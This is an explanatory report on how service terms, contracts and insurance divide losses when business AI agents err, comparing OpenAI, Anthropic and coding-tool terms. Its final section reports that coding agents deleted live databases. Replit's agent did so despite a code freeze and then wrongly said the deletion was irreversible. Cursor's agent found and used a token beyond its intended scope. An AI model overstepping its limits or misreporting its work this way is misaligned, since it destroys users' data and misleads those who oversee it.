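# Contracts, Service Terms and Insurance as Controls on Business AI Agents

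## The agreements and policies behind a business AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing a database, with limited human review. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can follow written instructions. Businesses connect these agents to email, accounting software and bank accounts. Companies use private documents (service terms between firms, negotiated purchase agreements and insurance policies) to settle much of what an agent may do and who bears the loss when it makes a mistake. Legislation adds some rules, but few that cover ordinary office work.

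AI agents can fail in ways that don't match any single defect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. The agent found and ordered drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but a lawyer would struggle to identify which promise about the product had been broken.

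### The chain of agreements

A manufacturer might use an AI agent to pay its invoices. The manufacturer is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. It subscribes to the agent from a supplier, a software company that rents the underlying model from a model provider. A parts vendor sends the manufacturer invoices and expects to be paid.

The first agreement is between the model provider and the agent's supplier. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent as a coordinating wrapper that sends each task to an outside model for a fee and uses other companies' software to carry out the steps. The supplier uses those tools at its own risk, under terms that someone may have accepted years earlier with little thought. So the supplier sells a product whose main parts it does not control. It also has few model providers to choose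 from. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at over 80% of the market for models that businesses access through a programming interface.

A business that deploys an agent usually subscribes on the supplier's standard terms, the published contract that applies unless the customer negotiates another. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that suppliers commonly provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and fitness for purpose. If the agent wrongly authorises a payment, the customer can bear the entire loss, even if it configured the agent correctly. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found similar terms among nine providers of AI coding tools. Users get rights in the output and remain responsible for it, while providers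 differ in how much indemnity they offer and where they cap their liability.

The manufacturer's contract with the parts vendor is an ordinary purchase contract and may not mention AI. The manufacturer owes the price whether a clerk or an agent sends the money, and a payment to the wrong company does not normally settle the debt. The vendor has no contract with the supplier or the model provider, so if the money goes to the wrong company, the vendor seeks payment from the manufacturer.

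Insurers stand beside this chain and can sell policies to every company in it. Trout and colleagues argue that model providers, suppliers and deployers all need two sorts of cover: for damage to their own systems and operations, and for claims by others. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents, so the case for more insurance comes from an interested party, although Trout and colleagues include academics and staff of established insurers.)

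### How contract terms divide a loss

Suppose the agent confuses two companies with similar names and sends $400,000 to the wrong one, which goes bankrupt before it can return the money. The manufacturer pays the supplier $60,000 a year for the agent. Four contract terms determine how much of the loss the manufacturer can pass on to the supplier.

A warranty is a promise about how a product or service will perform. If the supplier had warranted that the agent would pay only invoices that match a purchase order, the manufacturer could now claim for breach, but an "as is" clause removes that claim.

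An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from a stated kind of claim. A supplier might agree to cover the manufacturer's costs if an outsider sues over copyright in text that the agent wrote. According to Clifford Chance, standard indemnities tend to cover only intellectual property claims like this one, and do not normally cover what an agent does or fails to do. Such an indemnity would not cover a vendor's claim for its unpaid invoice.

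A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. Suppliers often set it at the fees the customer has paid, so here the manufacturer would recover at most $60,000 of its $400,000, even if it proved a breach.

Consequential loss is loss that follows indirectly from a breach. The usual example is the profit lost when the unpaid vendor stops deliveries and the factory stands idle for a week. Contracts commonly exclude such loss and often list lost profits and lost data specifically. Clifford Chance points out that these are among the harms a faulty agent is most likely to cause. Some legal systems forbid a supplier to exclude certain liabilities, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence, but this protection rarely covers a misdirected payment between two companies.

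The caps matter more when one fault affects many customers. If a change in the model causes the same mistake at 100 of the supplier's customers, each on the same terms and each losing $400,000, their losses total $40 million. The supplier owes them at most $6 million, and if its own contract with the model provider caps recovery at $2 million, it can recover no more than a third of that from the provider. The customers bear at least $34 million, although they played no part in the change. The figures are invented, but they follow from the ordinary practice of tying caps to fees.

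### Insurance along the chain

An insurance policy is a contract in which the insurer takes a premium and promises to pay for stated kinds of loss up to a limit. Three kinds of policy matter most for business AI agents.

| Kind of policy | What it pays for | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and certain publishing harms to others | The agent emails other firms that the parts vendor is a fraud, and the vendor sues the manufacturer for defamation |
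| Cyber | Losses from security failures, data breaches and, often, system outages | An intruder steals the agent's password and copies the bank details of the manufacturer's staff |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Claims that a service or technology product failed and cost a client money | The manufacturer sues the supplier over the $400,000, and the supplier's insurer pays for the defence and any settlement |

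None of these policies clearly covers the manufacturer's own $400,000 loss. General liability insurance covers harm to others. Professional liability insurance would protect the supplier against the manufacturer's claim, but the contract may already have limited that claim to $60,000 or nothing. Cyber insurance might cover the loss, but only if its wording includes mistakes that no attacker caused. Most policies still neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover, but some insurers have begun to add exclusions.

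Once an insurer has paid a claim, it may have a right of subrogation, which lets it take the policyholder's place and pursue whoever caused the loss. If the manufacturer's policy did cover the payment, its insurer could claim against the supplier. The insurer normally gets no better claim than its policyholder had, so the $60,000 cap would apply to it too. The terms a deployer accepts when it subscribes therefore affect how much its insurer can recover, and an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure and at what price) has reason to read them.

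The 100 customers in the example above also concern insurers, because a fault that produces claims under many policies at once creates accumulation risk. Insurers can't easily avoid this risk by spreading policies across different firms when those firms depend on the same three model providers.

### Four means of control

These documents do more than share out losses afterwards. They can influence how an agent behaves in four ways.

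Agreements can help control an agent by deciding who pays for a loss, since a company that expects to bear a loss has a motive to prevent it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on their users' accounts, proposes that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the authorised scope and for missing logs. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under this approach, the supplier would bear the $400,000 loss if the agent paid a company outside the approved list, and the manufacturer would bear it if its staff had switched off a required confirmation step. The paper offers this as a useful principle but does not show that it is the only correct rule.

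Standard terms put nearly all of the loss on the deployer. This is partly reasonable, because the deployer chooses how much the agent may spend and can easily require a person to approve any large payment. But the deployer cannot repair the model or rewrite the supplier's software, and a supplier that owes almost nothing for errors risks mainly its reputation. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* finds the customary allocation coherent for tools that people supervise closely but doubts that it suits agents that make long series of changes on their own.

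A contract or policy can also require safeguards directly. Trout and colleagues mention the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: to process input from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. The rule is meant to prevent an attacker's hidden instruction from leading straight to theft. An invoice agent usually needs all three powers, because it reads documents from outsiders, sees bank details and moves money. A manufacturer bound by the rule would have to remove one, most simply by having a person release the payments. Losing that automation is a real drawback, which is why a deployer may resist a condition that an insurer considers basic.

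Records are a third means. Logs show which model version was running, what the agent read and which tools it used. Without them, nobody can say whether the $400,000 error began in the model, in the supplier's software or in the manufacturer's settings. An investigator may also need to run the same instructions again on the model alone. Trout and colleagues conclude that an exclusion for losses caused by the model provider is effectively unenforceable without such evidence. Yet Clifford Chance warns that older technology contracts often give the customer no right to see an agent's logs, or even to suspend the agent in real time. Liability can also discourage good records. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that, in cyber insurance, companies have hidden the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

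Finally, a party can withdraw access or insurance cover. A model provider can close the supplier's account within minutes if its terms allow. An insurer usually acts more slowly, by declining to renew a policy at the end of the year, though it may refuse a claim sooner if the policyholder has let a required certificate lapse. Both steps can hurt parties that did nothing wrong. When the model provider cuts off the supplier, every customer's agent stops, including those that were paying the right people. When an insurer withdraws, the company it covered may have less money to pay an injured outsider who sues.

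### What statutes require

In the European Union the main statute is the AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists high-risk uses including recruitment, credit scoring and safety components, but not paying invoices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The manufacturer must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Act sets no level they must reach. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has also required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*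 (2026) place that duty on the provider, which would be the manufacturer only if it had built the agent itself or had it built under its own name. Data protection law also applies where invoices contain personal data. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies mostly on general law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on contracts made through "electronic agents" that nearly every state has adopted, as well as agency law by analogy and negligence, with state AI statutes still emerging. None of these rules sets a payment limit for an invoice agent or divides the loss from a mistaken payment between deployer and supplier. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and the EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product,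 compensate individuals and not companies. Lawmakers have concentrated on safety and fundamental rights and left most commercial losses between businesses to their contracts.

Even where the AI Act regulates closely, it relies partly on contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 amendment adds fines for breaching that duty. The manufacturer's supplier has weaker rights because its invoice agent is not high-risk. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give information and documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The supplier must still negotiate for technical access to the model and for information from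 the makers of its other tools.

### What good private control would look like

Terms can restrain a party only if they are enforceable. Enforcement requires a valid clause and a party that has the evidence to prove a breach and enough at stake to bring a claim. A duty to keep logs is of little use to a manufacturer that has no right to read them, and few companies will litigate for years when the amount they can recover is capped at $60,000.

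Good terms can also indirectly help the people an agent harms. A contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it, so the parts vendor gains nothing directly from the supplier's warranty to the manufacturer. The vendor benefits only if the warranty, or an insurance policy, leaves the manufacturer able to pay. The same holds for a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects or a customer whom it misinforms, because generous terms between supplier and deployer matter less to them than whether the company they can sue has money.

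The terms should become stricter or more expensive as the risk rises. If the manufacturer raises the agent's payment limit from $500 to $500,000, the largest possible single error grows a thousandfold, but the subscription may cost the same, and a liability cap tied to fees would not change either. An insurance premium could rise with the risk, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to base it on tests of the particular system, the safeguards around it and the sector where it works. A flat premium does not reward caution, and careful companies find it too expensive and drop out, which leaves the insurer with the careless ones.

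## Suppliers' standard terms: OpenAI's rules for agents and how others compare

OpenAI sells both models and finished agents, so it is a model provider to some businesses and a supplier to others. On 29 September 2026 it launched dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents, with specialist versions for organisations. CBS News reports in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that they are intended for office tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems.

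A business that deploys such an agent accepts several documents. The Services Agreement is OpenAI's main contract with business customers and contains the liability cap. The Service Terms add rules for particular products and prevail if the two conflict. The rules for agents are in the 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). OpenAI's *Terms & policies* also lists separate terms for its payment wallet, its financial tools and its business profiles in ChatGPT.

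### What the customer must do

Section 14 of the Service Terms, headed "Dots and Agentic Features", has three paragraphs. Under the first, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on the customer's behalf. It makes no exception for an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If a manufacturer tells its agent to pay only approved vendors and the agent pays someone else, the manufacturer is still responsible. *Delegation Rights* would put that loss on the agent's provider.

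The second paragraph requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The customer must set clear instructions and suitable limits, and review what the agent does and writes. This part of OpenAI's terms follows risk most closely, because it would require closer oversight of an agent that pays $50,000 invoices than of one that books meeting rooms. But it sets no threshold and specifies no approved method, so a finance manager who checks a sample of payments every Friday can't know in advance whether that is enough. The duty is also hard to reconcile with a product sold on its ability to work unattended.

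The third set of rules covers payments. The customer must have permission to use any account or payment method it gives the agent, must provide purchase guidance and monitor its accounts, and is responsible for the transactions. If something goes wrong, the customer must promptly report the error to its bank or payment provider. This duty is sensible because a bank is more likely to stop a recent transfer than an old one, but it also directs the customer to the bank or provider, rather than OpenAI, for a remedy.

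Section 14 sets no penalty for poor oversight, but other clauses can penalize it. The Services Agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 lets the company suspend a customer that violates it. The customer must also pay OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs when a third party brings a claim related to use of the services in breach of the agreement. If an agent sent a defamatory email and the victim sued OpenAI, the company could argue that the customer breached section 14 by letting the agent send emails unreviewed, and so must pay. An arbitrator would then decide what oversight had been "appropriate", and the need for a missing check looks more obvious after the harm than before it.

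Two other parts of the Service Terms extend the customer's responsibility to software made by others. Section 7 covers apps, which let ChatGPT exchange information with outside programs and act in them. The customer is solely responsible for actions taken through an app and uses it at its own risk. OpenAI may review apps but does not have to, and it warns customers in capital letters not to enable one unless they know and trust the underlying application and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. A manufacturer that connects its agent to email, accounting software and a bank portal would have three more contracts and three privacy policies to read. Section 5 contains a similar warning about agents that other businesses build inside ChatGPT. Either OpenAI or the builder can remove such an agent at any time, for any reason and without notice, even if a customer relies on it.

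### An indemnity for intellectual property claims

OpenAI promises to pay for one kind of claim over its systems' output, an outsider's allegation that a customer's use or distribution of that output infringes an intellectual property right. This indemnity covers customers who use the API (the programming interface) and those on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not those on ChatGPT Business. It does not cover defamation, a privacy breach, a deleted file or a payment to the wrong company.

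It also lapses in six situations. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| When the output indemnity does not apply | How a business agent could get there |
|---|---|
| The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output infringed or was likely to | An employee tells the agent to imitate a rival's catalogue photographs |
| They disabled, ignored or did not use OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features | An engineer switches off a filter that slows the agent down |
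| Someone modified or transformed the output, or used it with products that OpenAI did not provide | The agent writes code that goes into the company's own software |
| The customer had no right to use the input or the training files behind the output | The agent summarises a market report that the licence forbids staff to copy |
| The claim concerns trademarks and the use of output in trade | The agent designs a product label that resembles another firm's |
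| The output comes from a third party's content or service | The agent copies text from a connected app |

The third row matters most for agents because they are meant to work inside other companies' software, whereas a person can publish a chatbot's text untouched. On a literal reading, the indemnity would not cover ordinary use of an agent, because it "does not apply where" someone has combined the output with another product, even if the combination had nothing to do with the claim. An arbitrator might well read the clause more narrowly, because otherwise the indemnity would cover very little. But OpenAI's separate indemnity for the services themselves, in the 2025 Services Agreement, removes cover only "to the extent" that a claim arises from such a combination, and the output clause lacks those words.

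OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services, which are features offered in preview or for early testing. It supplies them as is, without promising that they will run uninterrupted or that the customer's content will be safe from loss. The 2025 OpenAI agreement also excludes all liability connected with them. A manufacturer that turns on a preview feature to let its agent reconcile bank statements can therefore recover nothing from OpenAI if the feature causes a loss, whereas under the cap it could have recovered a limited amount.

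Under the 2025 agreement, no liability cap applies to the output indemnity, and OpenAI may not materially reduce the indemnity without the customer's written consent. The indemnity may be the most valuable promise in the contract for a publisher or an advertising agency, whose main legal risk is copyright, but it is worth much less to a company whose agent pays bills.

### Twelve months' payments

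The liability cap is in section 14.2 of the Services Agreement, which is separate from the Service Terms and their section 14. The 2025 text limits each party's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event that caused the liability. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, to the indemnities, or to the customer's duty to pay its fees.

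ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the current agreement, which replaced that version, to 1 January 2026. According to the service's machine-written summary, a customer can still recover at most what it paid in the past twelve months. In April 2026, OpenAI agreed a version for United States government buyers that changes several other clauses but keeps the twelve-month limit.

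The cap depends on fees already paid, so it is lowest when the agent is new and staff know least about its mistakes. A customer that pays $5,000 a month has a cap of $5,000 if the agent fails at the end of the first month, and $60,000 if it fails after a year. Charging by usage can also leave the cap low when the potential loss is high. An agent that handles ten very large transfers a year may run up a smaller bill, and so have a lower cap, than one that answers thousands of harmless emails.

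A separate clause excludes indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits. Its exceptions include a breach of confidentiality by either side and OpenAI's failure to follow its own security measures. So if an intruder got into the manufacturer's account because OpenAI had neglected those measures, the manufacturer could claim its lost profits. The twelve-month cap would still apply, because the clause that sets it has no security exception.

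To recover even the capped amount, a customer must show that OpenAI breached the agreement. The most promising basis is OpenAI's warranty that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation. If the documentation describes an approval step before payments and a software fault skips it, the customer would have a fair argument. The argument would be much weaker if the agent misread an invoice, because the agreement disclaims any promise that content will be accurate.

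The contract is harsher on companies that build on OpenAI's models. Under the 2025 text, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications, and the liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. A software firm that builds an invoice agent on OpenAI's models therefore has unlimited liability to OpenAI for third-party claims about the agent. If the model caused the error, the firm can recover at most a year's payments from OpenAI.

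### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of the Claude models. They resemble OpenAI's terms on the main points but have no clause specifically for agents. The differences matter mainly to companies that have built their own products on Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for actions | The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and, under section 14 of the Service Terms, for an agent's actions, oversight and payments | The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must judge where output needs human review |
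| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only, without a cap | Intellectual property claims only, without a cap |
| Liability cap | Payments in the twelve months before the event, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Fees paid in the previous twelve months, with no such exception |
| Power to suspend | A legal requirement, a breach by the customer, or a security emergency | A legal bar, a breach of law or usage rules, a risk to the services, a material rise in cost, or the loss of a vendor's service |

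Anthropic's indemnity is probably the more useful of the two for an agent. It covers claims over Anthropic's training data as well as claims over output, and its exclusions apply only to the extent that the claim arises from the excluded conduct. If a coding agent inserts a copyrighted routine into the manufacturer's software, the infringement comes from the routine, so combining it with the manufacturer's own code should not end the cover. The indemnity does exclude trademark claims and claims arising from the customer's changes or from the use of a patented invention that appears in the output. The patent exclusion could affect an agent that designs machine parts.

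Customers have a narrower duty to cover Anthropic against claims than they have under OpenAI's terms. They must cover claims about the data they supplied and about use that breaks Anthropic's usage policies or restrictions, but not every claim related to their application. For a small supplier, this difference could matter more than the liability cap.

Anthropic gives customers less than OpenAI does on warranties and the liability cap. It provides the services "as is", with no promise that they will match their documentation. As far as the law permits, the cap applies to negligence and to loss that Anthropic could have foreseen. The excluded losses include lost data, revenue and goodwill, and the cost of buying a substitute. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower, and offer no indemnity. This is slightly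 more generous than OpenAI's complete exclusion, but few companies would bring a claim for $1,000.

The suspension clause should worry a supplier most. Anthropic may cut off access if providing it would materially increase its costs, or if one of its own vendors withdraws a service it needs. A customer cannot prevent either. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is resolved, but it accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost profits and data. It may also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lists fewer grounds for suspension and commits the company to reasonable efforts to keep a security suspension narrow. A payroll firm that runs its agent on a single model should plan for a sudden stoppage under either contract.

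Both companies require disputes to go to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, in which many claimants sue together. If one change to a model caused the same error at 100 businesses, each would have to bring its own case, for a sum limited to the fees it had paid the supplier. Legal costs could easily exceed that sum. Because arbitration is usually confidential, other customers may never learn how an arbitrator interpreted these clauses.

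### Coding tools, including Microsoft's and Google's

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* looks at more of the market through the terms for agents that write and change software, an early group of business agents. The study began with a published survey of 90 coding assistants, added widely used tools from industry summaries, and kept those whose terms were publicly available. That left nine tools, including Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and 14 documents, all accessed on 12 February 2026.

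Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted clauses under four headings: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility and liability, use of customers' data, and any language that anticipates automated or delegated work. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. Related clauses could fall under different headings. For example, OpenAI's grant of ownership in the output went under the first heading, and the duty to check that output for accuracy went under the second. The reading was careful, but it covered a small collection of documents and did not examine how often anyone enforces the clauses.

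The 14 documents treat delegating a task to software as a form of use, so a company is responsible for what the software does, however many steps it takes on its own. The same rule applies when a company uses a spreadsheet. When a company delegates a purchase to a human agent, by contrast, its legal responsibility normally depends on what authority the agent had and whether the other side had reason to believe the agent had it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* calls the documents' approach an incomplete abstraction and suggests dividing responsibility among the people who start a task, approve the plan, carry out the change and put it into service.

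The researchers used OpenAI's Service Terms of 9 January 2026, published more than eight months before dots appeared. The November version uses the language of delegation, such as "authority" and actions on the customer's behalf, but allocates responsibility the same way as for a spreadsheet.

The nine suppliers differ more over who pays when outsiders sue. GitHub makes Copilot users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Google's general terms let users keep ownership of their content and include the usual disclaimers. Replit, which hosts software projects, requires users to cover any loss it incurs because of their use of the platform. Cursor, a code editor, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also require users to indemnify them, but for a narrower range of claims. If a copied routine leads to a lawsuit, OpenAI or Anthropic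 may pay for the developer's defence under a business contract, while JetBrains may expect the developer to pay for JetBrains's defence.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* relies partly on consumer terms, which limits what it can show about businesses. It covers Anthropic's Consumer Terms, OpenAI's Terms of Use for individuals and Google's general Terms of Service. Anthropic's Consumer Terms limit liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater, and place use of the service's "actions" solely at the user's risk. A company with a commercial account has the twelve-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity instead. For Amazon's tool, the study used only a service level agreement from April 2023. The study is good evidence that suppliers share a basic approach, but weaker evidence about what a business customer could recover.

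The study also finds that the documents restrict what users may do but leave enforcement to the users, with no technical mechanism to make an agent obey. Developers usually see the terms once, when they open an account. As one remedy, the study discusses putting rules into the instruction files that many coding agents already read, such as AGENTS.md. A company could write its approval policy there in language the agent can process. That would make compliance more likely, but an agent could still fail to follow an instruction, and the customer would be responsible under the contract if it did.

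### How common these terms are

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that certifies how fair technology contracts are. Mack published them in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (2025), through CodeX, a centre at Stanford Law School. The figures compare AI contracts with those for software as a service, ordinary software that customers use online by subscription.

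| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product complies with its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights in customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack also reports that 33% of the AI suppliers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, without a matching figure for other software.

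The article reports that 88% of AI suppliers cap their liability, but it has no figures on how high the caps are. The 88% has been misreported as the share of suppliers that cap liability at one month's fees. On a subscription of $60,000 a year, a one-month cap would be $5,000, a twelfth of what the OpenAI and Anthropic caps would allow an established customer.

The article doesn't give the size of the AI sample either. It draws on a platform that holds thousands of technology agreements, but describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling". Producing all the AI percentages would take at least 24 contracts (21 with a supplier cap, nine with a customer cap and four with a documentation warranty), and the real number may be far higher. With only 24, chance alone could shift the 88% figure for supplier caps by about 13 points in either direction, enough to explain the seven-point gap in those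 caps. Chance probably wouldn't explain the 25-point gap in documentation warranties, provided that the contracts were reasonably typical.

The missing warranties are therefore the most informative result. Liability caps, which limit the amount of a claim, are normal throughout the software business, but AI suppliers seem unusual in how little they promise about what the product will do. Without a warranty, a customer may have no claim at all.

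The percentages are shares of suppliers, not customers, and the largest model providers are not typical. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer the indemnity that two-thirds of Mack's AI suppliers withhold. OpenAI's 2025 agreement includes the documentation warranty and lets the company use customers' content to improve its services only if they explicitly agree. Anthropic may not train models on its commercial customers' content unless they opt in through a separate programme. A business that buys from a small supplier should expect worse terms, even when its agent runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

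### Why suppliers want limits

Suppliers have a serious argument for these terms beyond the fact that customers control an agent's access and spending. The same model might draft birthday messages for a florist and release payments for a shipping company, and the company that sells it may be unable to tell the two uses apart. When businesses use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, Anthropic normally has no technical access to their inputs or outputs. It would be odd to hold Anthropic responsible for a payment limit it could not see or change.

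The other argument for limiting liability is price. Under Anthropic's terms, both parties agree that they relied on the limits of liability and that these form an essential basis of the bargain. In effect, they agree that the fee would be higher without the limits. Suppose one customer in 100 suffers a $400,000 error each year. Full liability would cost the supplier an average of $4,000 per customer, about 7% of a $60,000 subscription. Many customers might be willing to pay that. But a uniform surcharge would make the florist pay for the shipping company's risk, and it would not prepare the supplier for a single fault that affected 100 customers at once. Price is therefore a much better argument for having some limit than for setting it at exactly one year's fees.

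Mack reports that suppliers also object to performance warranties because AI is probabilistic. The same request can produce different results, which they say makes rigid promises hard to enforce. This is a fair objection to guaranteeing every answer, but a weaker one to promising an error rate over many transactions or warranting the ordinary software around the model. That software can enforce a strict spending limit, for example, even if the model's judgement varies. Mack suggests warranties that vary with the complexity of the task, or warranties backed by insurance.

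How much a supplier can see also depends on the product. Anthropic's lack of access does not extend to what it calls Covered Models, whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety even when a customer uses them through a cloud platform. OpenAI has more control over dots than a company that only rents out a model. The customer defines what a dot may do on its own, but OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a computer for each dot and a separate check before it acts. OpenAI designed that check, and only OpenAI can repair it. If the check wrongly approves a payment, section 14 still makes the customer responsible for the transaction, and a claim against OpenAI would probably depend on whether the product's documentation had promised that the check would work.

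## Two deleted databases: who bears the loss

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small business's live database without being asked to. Both businesses got their data back within days. Their suppliers' terms promised very little of the help they received, and a customer with a larger or more lasting loss would have had few legal claims.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

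Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who build and sell subscription software. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, describes how Lemkin built a web app entirely on Replit. Replit's agent helped write the code, and Replit hosted the database, so the agent could reach the live data without a separate password.

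Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) quotes a second instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered everything, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that undid database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its wrong answer would have harmed him more than the deletion did.

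Most of the published detail comes from Lemkin, whose blog and posts are the basis of The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit did not dispute the deletion. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, refunded Lemkin and promised to isolate the agent from live systems. The newsletter does not give the amount of the refund and is weak evidence that Replit paid one.

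Replit probably did not owe Lemkin the refund or the new safeguard. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* quotes Replit's terms of 8 August 2025, which date from three weeks after the deletion. In them, Replit warns that code from its AI may be wrong or incomplete, accepts no liability for the accuracy of content and disclaims liability for losses caused by errors in the service. If the July terms were similar, Lemkin bore the risk of both the deletion and the false advice about recovery. He would also have had little to claim if the rollback had failed, even though it was part of the product he was using.

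### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account of the deletion comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

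On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It needed access to Railway to do that, so it searched the company's files and found an API token, a long password that lets one program give commands to another. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too.

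Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but the written rules were less clear than Crane suggests. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The rule's purpose is clear, but a supplier's lawyer could argue that the agent had not broken its wording.

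Crane also relies on what he calls the agent's written confession, in which it listed the principles it had violated. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what happened inside it. Replit's agent had been wrong about something as simple as whether a rollback would work. The token and the deletion request are much better evidence, and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms both.

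PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

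More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted him on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both men confirmed this. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the old API route the agent used had made the backups look unavailable. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports a lasting three-month gap in the data, but it probably describes the situation on Saturday, before the recovery.

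Railway then changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours and can be undone in the meantime, as deletions through its dashboard already could. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions any payment or credit to PocketOS. The Deep Dive found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### What Cursor's terms promised

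The Cursor terms in force at the time took effect on 13 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) captured them five days after the deletion. According to its summary, users alone are responsible for evaluating what the AI suggests, and they assume all the risk of letting Cursor execute code without review. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor's June 2025 terms already put all the risks of using AI suggestions on users.

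The current version of Cursor's *Terms of Service* lists data loss among the risks of automatic execution and caps Cursor's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. That version dates from August 2026, but the cap may well have been the same in January, since the main changes listed in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) concern disputes and time limits.

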